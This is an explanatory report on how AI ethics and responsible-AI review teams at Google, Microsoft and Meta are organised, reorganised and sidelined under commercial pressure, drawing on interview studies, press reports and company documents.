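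Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected that if something went wrong close to a launch, he would be the one who saw it and might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He also said ethics workers could be under pressure to tell a team to cancel a product when they were not senior enough to make that decision.

Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. These people could feel a stronger duty to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and some met more hostility when they spoke up. One woman of colour said she had to stay diplomatic in response to remarks that reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

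Any reviewer who delays a launch is likely to annoy someone, so a company cannot remove this risk completely. A formal procedure can reduce it by making objections a normal part of the job. A few people told Ali and colleagues that their companies now required an impact assessment at the start of product development and committee approval for sensitive uses, and they generally liked this arrangement. Many interviewees wanted AI ethics to follow the example of privacy and security, where companies had established checks, although earlier research had found that those fields also depend heavily on committed individuals.

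### What ethics staff manage to change

By 2023 some ethics teams had made progress in establishing procedures. Ahlawat and colleagues describe release reviews that began as optional and became compulsory. In these reviews, staff had to approve each stage, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether teams had chosen only flattering data. Ethics engineers had also built fairness measures into the systems that companies use for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. A product team could then see a change's effect on fairness alongside its effect on revenue without requesting a special study.

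Technical changes like these were easier to make than organisational changes. An ethics engineer can develop a measure with one willing product team, show that it works and offer it to others. A compulsory review needs support from senior management because many teams have to follow it, even unwilling ones.

The professionals had much less influence over what happened after they measured a problem, because reducing a harm often conflicts with a product team's goals, while measuring it does not. One scientist joined a major project three months before its launch and heard that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The scientist's company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release process, so such procedures don't guarantee that ethics findings will matter. They did give ethics staff a stronger position in negotiations. In one dispute over an AI system that generates content,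 the ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests. The product team refused to do so for one feature that it particularly wanted to sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had the most success when they could present a concern as a legal risk or a product fault. Companies also briefly gave ethics staff more power during elections, unrest or public scandals, and some of the changes lasted. One engineer developed a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content for such periods, and it grew into a broader project. Ethics staff therefore have a reason to prepare remedies in advance, for when executives are suddenly willing to listen.

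Concerns that fit none of these descriptions usually went nowhere. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no near-term legal risk and a fix would seriously harm the product's results, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Small groups of users were also at a disadvantage, because a change that affects few people has little effect on a company's main targets. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team objected that such content was too small a part of the site to matter. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product a company can release.

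An executive could defend this as good prioritisation, since a company can't fix everything and it makes sense to begin with legal duties and problems that affect many people. Several of the ethics professionals partly agreed. They saw their job as providing accurate information and thought product managers should make the final decision, since a product also has to be useful and affordable. But product managers have their own reasons to favour a launch, and the number of users affected doesn't show how badly each is harmed. A fault that deprives a thousand people of a job may be worse than one that slightly annoys a million.

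Even these limited gains were insecure. Some people in the study were laid off before or after their interviews. At one company, after a senior AI ethics employee was laid off, a volunteer informally took on some of the work.

### Red-teaming and advocacy

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, for example by finding questions that cause a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions. Deng and colleagues found more companies involving users in such tests, and Ahlawat and colleagues thought that red-teaming spread easily within a company because staff could adapt it to many kinds of product. Companies may also accept it easily because, like other forms of measurement, it finds problems without committing anyone to fix them. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed about generative AI said that people inside their companies had already known about faults that made the news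 after a release, but the companies had not made fixing them a priority.

The people who organise these tests also face obstacles. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders were often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders, and practitioners were unsure who had to approve a test or which safeguards they needed. Teams usually involved users only after settling the main features, so this testing had the same disadvantage as a late ethics review. When a company pays outside experts to do the testing, it also chooses what they assess and on what terms.

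Recent studies suggest that staff have become better at arguing for responsible AI with experience, but still face the main obstacles. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many fairness specialists had developed their own testing procedures and practical ways of dealing with office politics, but participants still complained that unreasonable deadlines kept them from testing as thoroughly as they could have. Deng and colleagues list this study and one by Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) among those in which leaders resisted staff who asked for responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

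### What the evidence leaves out

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers closely observe practitioners as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. The research therefore provides much more information about how staff experience their work than about what their teams achieve.

Interviews with ethics workers are a poor way to learn about launch decisions in particular, because these workers are often absent when managers make them. About a dozen of the 26 people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, or that ethics was only one of many things the teams considered. As in Metcalf and colleagues' study, product managers' own accounts are mostly missing.

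Who agrees to talk can also affect the findings. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Former employees may find it easier to speak and may be more critical, which would make companies look worse. But current employees with serious complaints may be too afraid to take part, which would make companies look better. Readers cannot tell from the interviews which effect is larger.

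The figure of more than 120 studies includes those that mention low priority without measuring it. Because the field is small, some of the studies may have interviewed people from the same companies, or even the same people. Still, the complaint appears over six years, in research on many different tasks and in several countries, so it probably has some basis. Most of the studies examined older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify people, and very few looked at companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

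The researchers have ties to the industry too. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, worked at Google. Such ties can help researchers understand a company and find people to interview, though they may also make some employees less willing to be frank. A Microsoft employee might be inclined to emphasise progress, but the review's most prominent finding about companies is unflattering, so the affiliation is not a strong reason to doubt it. The review also gives inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another.

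Ahlawat and colleagues propose that companies with a measure of bias in their A/B tests count how often a planned change exceeds the acceptable level of bias and how often managers approve such a change anyway. These counts would show much more directly than further interviews whether the ethics team's findings affect what the company launches.

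## Google: principles, an advisory council and a divided review team

Researchers who interview ethics staff usually hide the employer's name, so readers cannot tell who made a particular decision. More is known about Google, because protests, leaked documents and the company's own reports have revealed many of the executives and products involved. These sources cover eight years in which Google set up a review process and then reorganised it several times.

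### A staff protest and the AI Principles

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, and many of its employees learned this from press reports in March 2018. By April more than 3,000 employees had signed an open letter of protest. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* (2018) reports that the number later passed 4,000. The letter, quoted in AI Business (2018), objected to the work on moral grounds and warned that the project would damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent".

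At the start of June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google published its AI Principles a week later, and Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* (2018) describes them as the company's response to the conflict. Employees had forced the company to adopt rules, but executives decided what the rules would be. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had worked on them since the protest began, and 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reports that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other senior leaders also took part.

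The principles set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas. The list of excluded applications was more useful to a reviewer with little power, because colleagues can dispute whether a product benefits society more easily than whether it is a weapon.

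### How Google reviewed projects

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described the review process in December 2018. A Responsible Innovation team, which included social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases and any that affected several products. The reviewers considered how severe a harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it was. They had completed more than 100 reviews by that December.

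Projects generally entered review when a product, research or sales team submitted them. The cloud business, which sells computing and AI to other companies, also had its own committees for new products and unusual customer deals. A process that starts with a submission depends on the people who want to launch the product, and they may not recognise a problem or want to raise it.

Google did limit or turn down some work. Walker said that it had held back a general-purpose face recognition service for other companies' software while it worked through technical and policy questions, and that it had changed how it presented research on lip-reading software to make the technology's limits clear. In *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), the Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that the cloud business had refused to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. Its committee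 feared that a system trained on past loans would repeat past discrimination, so it decided to decline all creditworthiness deals until it could solve the problem.

The interview studies mostly lack evidence like the lending decision, in which Google gave up revenue on ethical grounds. But Google had not yet built the product, so there was no launch date to miss and the expected income was still uncertain. The decision shows that the committees could stop a proposal early on, but it is weaker evidence that they could stop a finished product that senior executives wanted.

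### An outside council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. Google's executives chose the members, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Critics also objected to the inclusion of the head of a drone company, and one academic member withdrew.

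Google cancelled the council on 4 April, saying that it could not work as intended, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council had not yet advised on anything, so its cancellation is poor evidence about whether outside advice would have changed a product. It does show how much an advisory board depends on the company that convenes it, because Google had chosen the council's members and topics and could end it without anyone else's agreement. Google's own executives still made the final decisions under the principles.

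### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group separate from the Responsible Innovation team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy these models use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

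In November a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected that she did not know who had criticised the paper or how they had reached their view. She set conditions for complying, including learning who had been involved, and said that if Google did not meet them she would agree a leaving date with the company. She also sent colleagues an email that criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

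Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the team had submitted the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that Google had respected her decision to resign. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. Whether or not she resigned, both sides agree that managers ordered the withdrawal of a critical paper and that its lead author at Google did not know who had objected.

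Google suspended Mitchell's access to its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had copied confidential business documents and other employees' private data to outside accounts, in breach of its code of conduct and security rules. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's treatment. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Both accounts could be true, since she could have broken a security rule while gathering evidence for a legitimate complaint. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have punished another manager as severely for the same conduct.

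Control over publishing mattered because the Ethical AI team had no say over launches. A published paper let outside scientists check a claim, and journalists, customers and regulators could then put pressure on the company. Stopping a paper could spare the company some of that pressure. In December 2020 Dave and Dastin reported that Google had introduced an extra check for papers on "sensitive topics", which required authors to consult legal, policy and public relations staff first. These topics included software that infers people's emotions or race.

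Companies have legitimate reasons to review research, including protecting trade secrets and catching mistakes. But an author who doesn't know who objected cannot tell whether the objection is scientific or commercial, so she cannot answer it.

Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported on 18 February that Google was bringing its responsible AI teams together under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* (2021), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, links the change to the uproar over the two researchers. The reorganisation came almost two years before ChatGPT, so the race to release chatbots cannot explain it.

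### Competition after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's executives treated it as a threat to their search business. In January 2023 Nico Grant reported in the New York Times on an internal presentation about the company's response. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and to use a process called "Green Lane" to get quicker approval from the staff who checked AI products for fairness. Because the presentation covered both ChatGPT and the review process, it is unusually direct evidence that a rival's product changed an ethics review.

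*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Karen Weise, 2023) reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Google's chatbot, Bard, because they thought its statements were inaccurate and dangerous. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation team, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected their assumptions and added further risks to the document. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, with restrictions, and called it an experiment.

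On either account, the reviewers could only advise on Google's most commercially urgent product. Google took the release decision out of their review simply by calling the product an experiment. The lending proposal had gone to a committee that could refuse it, which suggests that Google's reviewers had less authority when the company had more at stake. However, two cases from different parts of the company cannot prove a pattern.

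Competition also influenced Google's structure, although its effect is harder to separate from ordinary management. In April 2023 the company merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) said that the changes would speed up progress and help the company develop AI "safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) reported that responsible AI work would remain in Google Research, under James Manyika. The stated aim of faster progress is consistent with a response to ChatGPT, but merging two groups that did similar work also made sense without a rival.

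### The division of the Responsible Innovation team

In January 2024 Google broke up the team that had reviewed Bard. WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) cited four people familiar with the changes and reported that the team had lost its leader, Gennai. The team had belonged to the compliance and integrity office within global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. According to Best of AI's summary of the WIRED report, the team had about 30 people and had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year. That averages roughly 17 reviews per person, or one every three weeks, if one person handled each.

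Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* (2024) notes that about 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, a larger group that deals with abuse of Google's services. Google said that the move put responsible innovation at the centre of its trust and safety work and would make it stronger. Another summary, Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain* (2024), adds that it was unclear who would now review projects against the principles, and that some employees had not heard who would.

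Three months later, Google's memo *Building for our AI future* (2024) announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Ethics staff in the interview studies often struggled to find out which models existed, and working near the developers should help them hear about a model sooner. But it also means they report to executives whose main task is to produce better models.

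The public record does not establish whether competition caused the changes of 2024. The team's leader was leaving and Google was regrouping many other teams at the time, which could also explain the reorganisation. But the team's reviewers had objected to Bard less than a year earlier, and a company in a hurry might want fewer such objections. An outsider could tell these explanations apart only by knowing how many reviews led to a delay, a change or a refusal before and after the split, and the figure of 500 gives only the number of reviews.

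### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter set and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. In a joint post explaining the change, Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

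Google named competition between countries as a reason for the change. Commercial rivalry may also have mattered, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to US defence work during the previous year or so. Supporters could reasonably argue that a blanket ban stopped Google from helping a democratic government defend itself. But the revision weakened the reviewers' position. They could previously reject a weapons project because the old text banned it, whereas now they have to show that its likely harms clearly outweigh its benefits, which executives can easily dispute.

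In April 2026 Google made an agreement with the Pentagon that lets the military use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. Staff who objected had less to appeal to than the protesters of 2018, because the written promise those protesters had obtained was gone.

### Google DeepMind's councils and launch decisions

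Several bodies at Google now share responsibility for the safety of its most capable models. In March 2026 Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page described two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could match people at most intellectual work.

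Neither description gives a council the power to stop a release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives that power, at least formally, to a Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases." Its account of the forum does not say who the members are or who could overrule them. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on longer-term questions.

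Google DeepMind's safety framework sets out what the reviewers should assess. If a new model's test results reach an alert threshold, staff judge how close the model is to a "critical capability level" and draw up a response plan. A model at this level could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. For such a model, staff also prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

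The framework has become less specific about who makes that decision. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records that under Version 2.0, from February 2025, bodies such as the two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve response plans. A company post, Google DeepMind (2025), added that general release of a model at a critical level would follow only if a governance body approved the safety case. The governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is one paragraph long. It says that responsibilities are "clearly defined" and that escalation procedures exist, but it doesn't name any bodies.

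In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, welcomes the version's tighter security and earlier thresholds but notes that the text does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about several companies' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Google may have detailed internal rules, but if they are secret, outsiders cannot tell when an executive has broken them.

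Competition also affects how the framework defines acceptable risk. When Google assesses a model that could be misused, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival has already released a model that is just as helpful to hackers and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk, because hackers could use the rival's model anyway. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest, and a reviewer who asks for stronger safeguards has a weaker case each time a competitor launches a model.

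### The 2026 move to global affairs

In August 2026 Google changed the leadership of DeepMind. Hassabis said in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that he would advise the unit's leaders and work with Pichai on wider AGI questions, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge. Axios noted that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule and that OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models in the meantime. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) described a laboratory under strain.

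Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (2026), which relays the newspaper's account. Several asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

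Google replied that many teams worked on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models. In 2024 it had moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind to put them closer to the models, but now it was moving a responsibility team out. Each argument is reasonable by itself. A team outside DeepMind might be freer to criticise a model, since its managers would not be responsible for finishing it. But global affairs also lobbies governments for Google, and its executives have their own reasons to dislike alarming test results.

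The team's transfer was part of a broader integration of DeepMind into Google that had been under way since 2023. It also came while Google was trying to catch up with its rivals, so competition may have played a role. The 2023 presentation connected quicker fairness reviews to ChatGPT, but no published document similarly connects the transfer to a wish for faster launches.

Google announced its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity specialists, because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) suggests that Google also wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one Anthropic had over its Mythos models. Google published a 217-page safety report, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), welcomed its length but complained that Google sometimes chose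 comparisons that made the model look better. The responsibility team had changed divisions only weeks earlier, so Argon's cautious release is weak evidence of how much influence the team will have in its new position.

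## Microsoft and Meta: teams dissolved, review procedures kept

Google mostly moved its reviewers from one division to another. Microsoft closed a whole team in 2023 and Meta closed three between 2020 and 2023, but both companies kept procedures for reviewing products before launch. Their records help show what such procedures can do without the specialists who used to work alongside them.

### Microsoft's three groups

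By 2020 Microsoft had divided its responsible AI work among three groups. The oldest was Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a committee the company set up in 2017. Its members came from research, engineering, law and other departments. They advised senior executives on difficult questions and had no authority beyond that, but executives sometimes took their advice even when it was costly. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft research director who helped found Aether, said that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its work.

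Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, writes the company's AI rules. Its main document, the Responsible AI Standard, specifies what teams must assess and record before they release an AI product. The office also reviews the riskiest cases.

The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the principles. It belonged to Microsoft's Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes the team as a mix of engineers, designers and philosophers. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. A former employee said colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies".

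Suppose Microsoft wanted to sell software that answers telephone calls in a copied human voice. Aether might advise executives on how easily criminals could misuse it, and the Office of Responsible AI might decide which customers could buy it. The Ethics and Society team would work out with the designers how a confused caller could tell she was talking to a machine.

### How a sensitive use moves through review

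A product or customer project goes to the office's Sensitive Uses programme if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists them as a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Software used to prioritise patients for health care would meet the first criterion, and a camera system that could discourage people from gathering in a public square would meet the third.

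The team building or selling the system submits the case. Responsible AI "champions", who work inside the product groups, help colleagues follow the Standard. The office's staff then discuss the likely harms with the engineers or sales staff and advise on safeguards. The review can result in a set of conditions. Microsoft has said it turned down some projects after review because it was not confident it could carry them out responsibly.

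In 2022, Microsoft described its sensitive-use review of Custom Neural Voice, a product that can produce speech that sounds almost exactly like a particular person. The product can help someone who is losing her voice, but it can also help a fraudster. After the review, Microsoft restricted it to approved customers, defined acceptable uses in advance and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker had taken part. Microsoft still sold the product, but these conditions reduced the number of possible buyers.

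The programme has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. More than 450 of them came between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly double the average of about 240 a year over the first six years. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. The increase could mean that the programme is catching more risky projects or just that Microsoft is building more AI. Like Google's count of its reviews, the figure doesn't show how often a review changed a product.

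Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same year. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it added quality checks to make sure employees get the right requirements. The process saves experts' time but, like Google's, has the weakness of relying on what product teams report.

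A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents oversees the office and meets quarterly. It is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, who are senior enough that product teams have to take the programme seriously. But Scott is also responsible for getting new AI technology into Microsoft's products, and in 2022 a colleague named him as a source of the pressure that led to the Ethics and Society team being broken up.

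### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change. He said the pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high", and that the company wanted to do it very fast.

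An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had done to society. He refused because the pressures had not changed. He said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, because more of its work would happen inside the product teams. The seven who remained found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them in a video call that the company was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

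When Microsoft relaunched Bing with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Anyone who asked for a month's delay had to justify risking some of that revenue.

The recording is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than any available for Google's reorganisations, because the executive in charge gave that pressure as his reason. It explains the October cut better than the March closure, when Microsoft was also cutting jobs across the company.

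Microsoft replied that its investment in responsible AI was growing, and that over six years it had increased the number of people doing this work in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In a report the following year, it counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. This growth is compatible with the closure, since a company can employ more reviewers while eliminating a small group that looked for problems the rules did not yet cover.

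That group wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. In the memo, it warned of damage to artists' incomes and, repeatedly, to Microsoft's brand. Like the ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed, the team framed its concerns as losses the company could avoid.

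The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements may be accurate, because Microsoft could have made weaker changes than the team proposed.

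Microsoft has also gone ahead without a required review at least once, when a team was in a hurry. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests before the board reviewed the model.

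### Meta's three teams

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had a Civic Integrity team of about 200 people who worked on election interference, political misinformation and incitement. The company dissolved the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its staff to other groups. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, said this would let the company apply the team's work more widely. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, took the breakup as a sign that Facebook had stopped caring once the election was over. She later copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to US regulators and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021.

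One of the documents concerned a proposal to change how Facebook ranked posts. Since 2018 the company had aimed to increase what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The ranking system awarded points for the responses a post was likely to get. In an early version, a "like" was worth one point, a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The system also boosted posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Facebook's researchers had found that false, hateful and violent posts were especially common among reshared material.

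In April 2020, integrity staff proposed removing this boost. Facebook accepted the change for posts about civic matters and health. But Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal to Mark Zuckerberg, told colleagues afterwards that he did not think the company could apply it broadly. She wrote that he was open to testing it, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

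Under that condition, whether a change passes depends on its effect on the MSI figure and hardly at all on how much harm it prevents. Even a change that prevented a great deal of harm would fail if it noticeably lowered MSI, although a large enough reduction in harm could ordinarily justify some loss of engagement. The note is Stepanov's summary and may leave out some of Zuckerberg's reasons. He may, for example, have believed that MSI measured something good for users. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to share or comment on political posts.

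Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. About two dozen engineers, ethicists and other specialists had advised product teams on possible harms, with help from outside experts. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not guarantee them jobs. Taylor (2022), reporting on the closure for Fortune, noted that Meta's shares had lost more than half their value that year, amid disappointing earnings and doubts about its $10 billion investment in virtual worlds. Saving money is therefore a plausible motive, and the team was easy to cut because it brought in no revenue and no law required it.

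Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019 and dissolved it in November 2023. It moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and said it would continue to invest in safe AI. Press reports said the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying out its proposals. If so, dissolving the team removed less formal power than its name suggests, because it could already do little without the agreement of product managers.

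### The privacy review that Meta could not abolish

Meta's privacy review, by contrast, stems from a regulator's order. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 agreement about users' privacy. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted new obligations, which took effect in April 2020 under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

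The company must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and record whether the reviewers approved, conditionally approved or rejected it. Where the risk is material, as with products for children or products that use health data, the company must also write a Privacy Review Statement that lists the data involved, the risks and the safeguards, as well as any known safeguard it decided not to use and why.

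This last requirement creates the kind of record that ethics staff in the interview studies lacked. If a product manager rejects a safeguard because it would delay a launch, the company has to write down a reason that outsiders may later read. Compliance officers send the statements to the chief executive and an outside assessor every quarter, and the FTC can ask for them. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

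The order also bars Meta from removing the compliance officers responsible for the programme, or the assessor, unless a majority of an independent committee of its board agrees. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without managers present and reports every two years, for 20 years. An assessment may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

These protections are much stronger than anything the Civic Integrity team had, but they cover only personal information. "Integrity" in the order means keeping data from corruption and doesn't cover misinformation or violent posts. The order probably would not have applied to the dispute over reshares, since removing the boost would have changed what people saw without changing who had their data. The order requires a review but sets no maximum level of risk, so Meta can approve a risky product if it follows the procedure and protects data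 adequately.

The FTC's 2023 *Proposed Decision and Order* would have gone further, barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied. This would have given an outsider a form of blocking authority. Meta disputed the agency's power to rewrite the settlement, and the FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), records a decision on that question in January 2025.

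### Automating up to 90% of risk assessments

Meta had to keep its privacy review but could change who carried it out. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that, according to internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches.

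People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review would no longer be the default, and product teams would often decide whether to request it. Meta was considering automation even for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* adds, citing The Information, that privacy teams might lose their say over delaying launches. They could then advise on launches but not block them.

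Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the system's decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had reviewed the decisions they made repeatedly, written rules for them in advance, and had software apply those rules. One example was a standard set of rules for deleting data. Anything the software flagged or the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

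Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, so the two accounts differ more about what counts as a decision than about how the system works. A person who writes a rule that software later applies to 5,000 products has decided on the rule, but nobody has looked at the products. That is fine for deleting data on time but riskier when the danger depends on how people will use a feature.

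Suppose a product team wants to suggest new contacts to teenagers based on shared interests. The team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new data, and the software returns the usual privacy requirements. A human reviewer might have asked whether adults could use the suggestions to find children. The software's questionnaire will include that question only if somebody has already thought of the problem and added it. The privacy group EPIC similarly objects that a reviewer needs to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how it works.

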